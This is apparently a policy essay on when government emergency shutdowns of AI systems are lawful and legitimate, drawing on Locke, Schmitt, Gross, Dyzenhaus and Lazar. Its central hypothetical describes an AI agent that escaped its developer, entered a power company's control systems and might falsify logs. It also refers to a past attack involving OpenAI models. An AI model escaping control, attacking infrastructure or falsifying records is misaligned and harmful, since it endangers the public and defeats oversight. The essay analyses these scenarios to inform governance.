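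Judicial review must be fast to protect a developer, since a company may lose its customers before an ordinary case ends. Courts can act that quickly. In October 2025 a federal judge in Oregon blocked Trump's use of the National Guard in Portland about a week after he announced it, finding his reasons "simply untethered to facts". Review does not delay the government's response if the order stays in force while the judge considers it, although officials would have to prepare evidence during a crisis. Requiring a judge's approval in advance is slower, but the Cato Institute would require a warrant before the government froze Americans' assets under emergency economic powers. That rule suits a seizure of model weights better than a brief halt, because investigators can secure the machines while they wait for a judge.

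Compensating developers for unjustified shutdowns addresses careless use of emergency powers as well as malicious use. The Constitution probably does not oblige the government to pay for a short shutdown, so the legislature would have to create a right to compensation. Under a reasonable rule, the government would pay the developer if officials lacked adequate evidence or kept the order in force after the danger had ended, but would pay nothing if the developer's own negligence caused the emergency. Developers might also report incidents more readily if they knew that an unjustified shutdown would not ruin them.

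Compensating a company after a wrongful order does not delay the order, but the prospect of a large bill might make officials hesitate. If a wrongful halt cost a company $200 million, a secretary who had to pay from a limited budget might wait too long for certainty. The money should therefore come from general public funds. That would reduce the hesitation but also weaken the deterrent against misuse, so compensation works best alongside the other safeguards.

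### When hours matter

One objection to procedural rules is that an AI system may do irreparable harm while officials comply with them. Frazier answers that none of his reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. This is true of expiry, legislative approval and review after the order, but less clearly true of his requirement for independent findings. The law should therefore let officials briefly halt a system before those findings are made.

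A law could schedule almost all of the safeguards for after the shutdown. In the following example, the two-day hearing resembles the one for American food recalls, the seven-day report comes from Alex Sobel's British amendment, and the 14-day vote comes from Frazier. The other deadlines are illustrative.

| Time after the order | Requirement | Effect on the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Written reasons and a measure from the closed list | Up to an hour's delay |
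| 2 days | Hearing for the developer | Continues unless the evidence is inadequate |
| 3 days | Independent technical body checks the facts | Ends if the body rejects them |
| 7 days | Report to the legislature and publication of the reasons | None |
| 14 days | Vote by the legislature | Ends without approval |
| 30 days | New vote on fresh evidence | Ends without renewal |
| After it ends | Claims for compensation | None |

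Legal safeguards also did not cause the slow response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI needed no government permission to stop its own models, yet it took nine days after discovering their role to shut down the last version it found running. Adding reasons to the June order against Anthropic would not have delayed the order much either.

The schedule would work less well if serious AI incidents became frequent. A legislature voting on a new emergency every few weeks might approve them all without much thought, and the experts and judges would have less time for each. Goitein describes emergency powers as a temporary measure until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. If AI attacks became as constant as Rozenshtein expects, the legislature would have had that time and should deal with them through permanent laws that apply to every developer.

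## Judging whether an intervention is legitimate

Legal safeguards do not settle whether an intervention is right, because a law may be unjust or may not cover an emergency that nobody foresaw. In 1963 South Africa's parliament let the police hold suspects without charge until the police commissioner thought they had answered questions satisfactorily, for up to 90 days. Two judges ruled that denying books to one detainee, Albie Sachs, would punish a man whom no court had convicted. South Africa's highest court disagreed, because it thought the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees. David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* that this judgment led the security forces to believe they could torture people with impunity. The detentions were lawful, but the prisoners had no good reason to accept them as rightful.

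An unlawful act can be easier to defend. Suppose an AI agent has escaped by accident from an American developer. One night, engineers at a power company in Ohio find it in their control systems and cannot lock it out. They expect it to black out several cities before morning. It is running in a data centre in another state, on machines that nobody can identify, and the operator refuses to shut the data centre down. A federal official has a team that could do so remotely that night, but no law gives her that power and no court will rule before morning.

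Theorists of emergency power disagree about whether an official in her position may act, and about who should judge her afterwards.

### Acting without a law

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke defined the executive's "prerogative" as "the power of doing public good without a rule". He thought a ruler may act without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, if the act serves the public, because legislatures are slow, are not always in session and cannot foresee every accident. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

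The data centre is much like that house, so Locke would probably allow the shutdown. But prerogative belongs to the head of the executive, so the official would need the president's backing. Prerogative is also a stopgap until the legislature can meet, and the people may limit it by law. Her case would therefore be weaker if Congress had already refused to grant this power, as President Truman's was when he seized the steel mills.

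Locke saw that good rulers can set dangerous precedents, because worse successors claim the same freedom to act. He offered little to people whose ruler misused that freedom. He saw "no judge on earth" between them and a ruler who controlled when parliament met, so their last resort was an "appeal to heaven", meaning revolt. Revolt would not help a company whose data centre the government had wrongly closed. But a modern state does have judges for such a dispute, because courts can hear the company's claim and Congress can meet without the president's permission.

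The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt went much further in *Political Theology* (1922). He defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency so extreme that the state suspends its whole legal order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he argued that legal rules work only in normal conditions and that nobody can predict emergencies well enough to write rules for them. In his view, a constitution can at most name who decides. Whoever is actually able to suspend the law and restore order is therefore sovereign, whether or not the constitution recognises them.

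Schmitt's theory does not help the official in the Ohio emergency. She cannot suspend the American legal order, and she does not need to, because courts and police would keep working during a blackout. A president could claim to be the one who decides, but on Schmitt's account no one could judge that decision by a legal standard. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial.

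Schmitt's argument also proves less than he thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constitution can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit the measures that follow. Many democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the law altogether, yet they still have legal systems. Schmitt was right that lawmakers cannot list every measure an emergency might require. That is a reason to word some AI emergency powers broadly, but not a reason to let officials act without law.

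### Breaking the law openly

Most governments respond to an emergency by stretching existing law or passing new law to cover what they want to do. In *Chaos and Rules*, Oren Gross (2003) argues that this is dangerous because constitutional objections have rarely stopped a government in a serious emergency, and emergency measures tend to become a lasting part of ordinary law. He would rather leave the law intact and let officials break it in extreme cases, provided they admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to approve.

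Gross separates two questions that Locke treated as one. In Gross's view, an act can be the right thing to do in practice and still be a wrong for which the official must answer. Locke relied on the people's general consent, given in advance, to whatever served the public good, whereas Gross requires the people to explicitly approve the particular act after it has happened.

On this view, the official may shut down the data centre tonight, but she must say tomorrow that she broke the law and explain why. Congress could then pass an act protecting her from prosecution and lawsuits, or she could lose her job or go to prison. Even if the public approved, the data centre's customers might receive compensation. Gross expects this uncertainty to make officials think hard before they act.

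American history gives Gross's theory mixed support. President Thomas Jefferson believed that the Constitution did not allow him to buy Louisiana from France in 1803. He bought it anyway and wrote that Congress "must ratify and pay for it". But he admitted this in a private letter, which Gross concedes falls short of Jefferson's own standard. The openness that Gross demands was difficult even for a president who believed in it. General Andrew Jackson, however, was penalized for breaking the law. In 1815, after imposing martial law in New Orleans, he ignored a court order and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. A court fined him $1,000, which he paid himself, and Congress took 29 years to repay him.

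The public would find it harder to decide whether to approve of an intervention in an AI case. If the shutdown worked, people would have to assess the threat of a blackout that never happened, using logs that the agent might have falsified and the government might want to keep secret. Gross also designed his theory for violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorism, and set aside natural disasters. An accidental attack by an AI agent shares features with both kinds of crisis.

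### Staying within the law

Dyzenhaus doubts that officials who break the law in an emergency would stay uncertain about being forgiven. If the public or the legislature usually forgives them, later officials will expect forgiveness and act accordingly. After a few successful AI shutdowns, the next official might hardly hesitate to break the law.

Dyzenhaus also wants the law to govern emergencies, but he thinks that passing a statute is not enough. He distinguishes the rule of law, which protects people from arbitrary power, from mere rule by law, in which the government has a statute for whatever it does. A statute that exempts officials from all review creates what he calls a legal black hole. A grey hole gives the affected person some procedural rights, but too few to contest the decision properly. An AI developer would be in a grey hole if it had a right to a hearing but could not find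 out what its model allegedly did. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes do more damage than black ones because they let a government claim that it respects the rule of law.

Dyzenhaus would advise the official to look harder for a lawful route. She could wake a judge, or ask whether an existing statute, fairly read, covers part of what she needs. He draws on A. V. Dicey, a British constitutional lawyer who accepted that officials might sometimes be justified in breaking the law in an emergency. But Dicey did not recommend this as a method, and wanted Parliament to pass statutes that let officials act under the supervision of judges.

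Dyzenhaus's approach is a much better guide for Congress than for the official. It has been obvious at least since the Hugging Face attack that the government lacks the power to halt an escaped American system, so legislators could not call tonight's emergency unforeseeable. But their failure to act still leaves the official facing a possible blackout in Ohio. Dyzenhaus also relies heavily on judges, whose record in emergencies he describes as "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous".

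Lazar argues in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* that the same moral values apply in emergencies as in normal times. In her view, politicians could do anything if norms stopped applying, but the state could not protect its people if no departure from them were ever allowed. Governments already restrict rights for the sake of order every day, for instance when they imprison criminals. An emergency changes how much weight each value should get, because the threat is urgent and affects many people. For example, a power failure that closes every hospital is an emergency for the state, unlike one man's heart attack.

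The Ohio case meets both of Lazar's conditions. The official should therefore weigh the cities' safety against the losses of the data centre's customers and her duty to obey the law, as she would on any other day, and she remains accountable for the result. If the engineers expected the attack next month, most of the urgency would disappear, and she should go to Congress or a court. However, Lazar mainly aims to show how emergency powers could be justified, and does not give officials powers that no law provides.

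Lazar believes that Gross and Dyzenhaus both accept Schmitt's sharp division between rules and exceptions. This criticism fits Gross better than Dyzenhaus. *States of Exception in American History* (Gerstle and Isaac, 2020) summarises a later essay in which Dyzenhaus argues that a state with a real commitment to the rule of law can respond to emergencies both flexibly and forcefully. That position is fairly close to Lazar's.

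The official should probably shut down the data centre if the engineers' evidence is good and she has tried every lawful route. Gross gives the best account of what she owes the public after doing so. But each such shutdown would make the next one easier to excuse, so Dyzenhaus is right that Congress should not leave officials to rely on being forgiven afterward.

### Who should decide

An elected government has the best general claim to decide, because voters can remove it and it has to consider everyone's interests, including those of the data centre's customers. The claim is weaker in the first hours of an emergency, when a few appointed officials act before the legislature can meet. A majority may also let a measure continue if its burdens fall on others. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, whose proposal Dyzenhaus discusses, would require a larger majority each time the legislature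 renewed an emergency, so that eventually even a small minority could end it.

Technical experts can estimate how likely the agent is to cause a blackout and whether closing the data centre would prevent it, but they have no special knowledge of how much harm to the data centre's customers is acceptable. Officials should treat the experts' factual findings as binding as far as possible, but the choice between harms is political.

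Developers know their own systems best and can usually stop them without any emergency power. They have also begun to propose industry-wide rules. According to Perez, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. These proposals may well reduce the danger, but they don't settle who could stop a system already running. They also let a few unelected executives set the terms on which everyone else bears the risk.

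Foreigners often have the least say in whether a state intervenes. A blackout that began in Ohio in 2003 cut off power to millions of people in Ontario, and an AI attack on the same grid could do so again. Canadians do not elect the officials who regulate American developers. An American intervention could also harm them if it shut down a data centre that a Canadian hospital depended on. The June 2026 order against Anthropic deliberately cut off foreign users, and no one had to consult them or their governments first.

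Under one democratic principle, everybody affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied strictly, this would give most of the world a vote on every frontier model, and a foreign veto could stop an urgent shutdown. Under a weaker, more practical version, foreign governments should receive a warning when a system or its shutdown endangers their people, and should be able to submit evidence to any review of the decision. This matters particularly for Gross's theory, because an American public might readily approve an act whose harms fell mostly on Canadians.

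### Private power and state power

Part of the argument for state intervention is that companies answer to too few people. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites three reasons why the law struggles to control large technology companies. The companies can use AI to get around existing rules. They operate across borders, while enforcement is divided among small national agencies. Many also supply governments with security and surveillance tools, which gives officials their own reasons to keep the technology secret.

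Veitch also claims that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power to which the distinction between legal and illegal cannot apply. This seems too strong. A government can use the law to give orders to an AI agent's developer without treating the agent as a wrongdoer, and the US government got two leading models taken offline within hours of sending a letter. His point about dependence is more convincing. He notes that a senior executive of Palantir, a data analysis company, said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A government that could not function without a company's software would find it hard to switch that software off, even if it clearly had the legal power to do so.

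The opposite argument is that the state is the more dangerous holder of power. It has police, prisons and an army, and people cannot opt out of it the way customers can often leave a company. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, warns that extreme partisanship and the technological manipulation of information have made it easier and more tempting for a president to invent a crisis. A government may also use a power before it knows what it wants. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation complained that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards a powerful model would have to meet before its broad release.

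Both arguments are sound, but they support different conclusions. The lack of private accountability is a reason to let someone outside the company stop its system, while the danger of state power is a reason not to let them run the system or choose its political opinions. Neither argument helps much when a government and its main AI supplier want the same thing, so courts, legislatures and foreign governments need their own access to the facts.

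### Questions to ask of any intervention

The theories and the competing claims to decide suggest seven questions:

1. Was the danger so urgent and widespread that ordinary methods would have come too late, on evidence that an outsider could check?
2. Was there a lawful way to meet the danger, and did officials try it first?
3. If officials had a legal power, could somebody independent effectively contest how they used it?
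4. Did officials say openly what they had done, including any law they had broken?
5. Who could reject the act afterwards, and would a rejection cost the officials anything?
6. Would people accept the same power in the hands of a government they distrusted?
7. Did those who bore the risk, including foreigners, receive a warning, reasons and a chance to object?

The official who shut down the data centre could give good answers to most of these questions, although she had no legal power. The June 2026 order does worse, even if a court would have upheld it. Anthropic could have sued, but the government withheld its reasons, and foreign users lost access without a chance to object. The government lifted the order after 18 days, which counts in its favour. It is still unclear whether the danger was urgent enough, because the public has not seen the evaluation officials said they relied on.
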